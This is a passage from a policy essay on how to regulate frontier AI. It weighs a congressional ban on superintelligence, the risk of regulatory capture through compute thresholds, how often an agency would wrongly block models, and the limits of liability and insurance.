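Some members of Congress want Congress to make this decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The bill's advantage is that elected officials would settle the question in public, but they would do so once, before anyone knows what a safe superintelligence might look like. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

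Two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had said how pacing would work, and that politicians would rush to adopt a flawed version if nobody prepared a better one. Amodei's principles are a partial answer, but they are an outline, and an agency would still have to work out the thresholds.

### Would companies write the rules for themselves?

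Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it, or when a leading company shapes the rules to hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The accusation became more persuasive in October 2026, with the leak of a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the bill, particularly on whether it would override state laws.

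Hot Air complains more precisely that the draft counted a model as frontier if its training took 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. California and New York use 10²⁶, and today's strongest models take about 10²⁷. At the H100 speed assumed earlier and a rent of $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $5.6 million. Many start-ups could spend that much, so the rule might burden companies far from the frontier, although Amodei says he does not intend this.

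The flaw is easy to fix. A federal law could use a higher training threshold or, like SB 53, apply its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. So although the complaint is a good reason to read the bill closely, it is a weak argument against having any bill.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture explains Anthropic's campaign. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and most are wary of the industry (UA.News). He is probably right about the main principles, but capture is a greater danger in technical details, such as a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because few voters will ever have an opinion about them.

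Capture could also happen through the evaluators. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or received money from them, or hope to. Licensing rules could forbid evaluators to hold shares in a developer or to join one soon after an evaluation, but strict rules would shrink the already small group of eligible experts.

### Officials can be wrong too

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The complaint is somewhat unfair, because Amodei's June essay asked for protections against political favouritism and his plan includes an administrative process for blocking a model, though a process can't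 ensure that officials use good judgement.

Suppose five models in every hundred are dangerous, and an agency catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. Companies could truthfully complain that most blocked models were safe. The agency might still be worth having, because releasing a dangerous model might do far more harm than delaying a safe one by some months.

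A regulator that lacks expertise is more likely to make both errors. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on the companies' engineers.

Bank supervision, which Amodei offers as a model, has failed in a different way. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. OpenAI's staff also saw the warning signs in June 2026 and let the test continue. Embedded evaluators will be most useful if they can stop a training run or at any hour call someone who can.

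These failures are a reason to have a competent agency with clear powers. They are a reason to leave the decision to developers only if developers make fewer mistakes or have better reasons to avoid them. But a developer has more to gain from going ahead than an agency does.

### Liability and insurance

Governments could avoid setting a limit in advance by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers, who know their models best, would then have a reason to find the cheapest precautions. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside regulation, even for companies that comply with the law. He would make companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which leaves the public to bear the cost of accidents that happen despite such care. Strict liability would put that cost on the developer, whether or not anyone was careless.

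Either rule works only up to the amount a company can pay, because the company loses nothing more once the harm exceeds that amount. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, nearly seven times Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion when it went public.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to get around this by adding punitive damages to smaller cases. Suppose a careless design has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would leave $1 trillion of harm unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million. For the company to expect to pay that much, a court ruling on the smaller accident would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages. The proposal is ingenious, but the court would need to know the probability of the catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has also said that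 punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and these would be 200 times.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to check a company's work. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for a laboratory to test electrical equipment because unsafe wiring cost them money. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed to separate its agents, or charge it more. But AI insurers have far less to learn from than fire insurers, who had records of thousands of fires. In 2025, some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they doubted they could price even everyday failures.

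The American nuclear industry insures itself through a common pool of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens if an accident costs more. A similar pool for AI could cover the damage from an attack like July's, or part of the damage from a botnet. Extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate, so somebody would still need the power to refuse permission beforehand.
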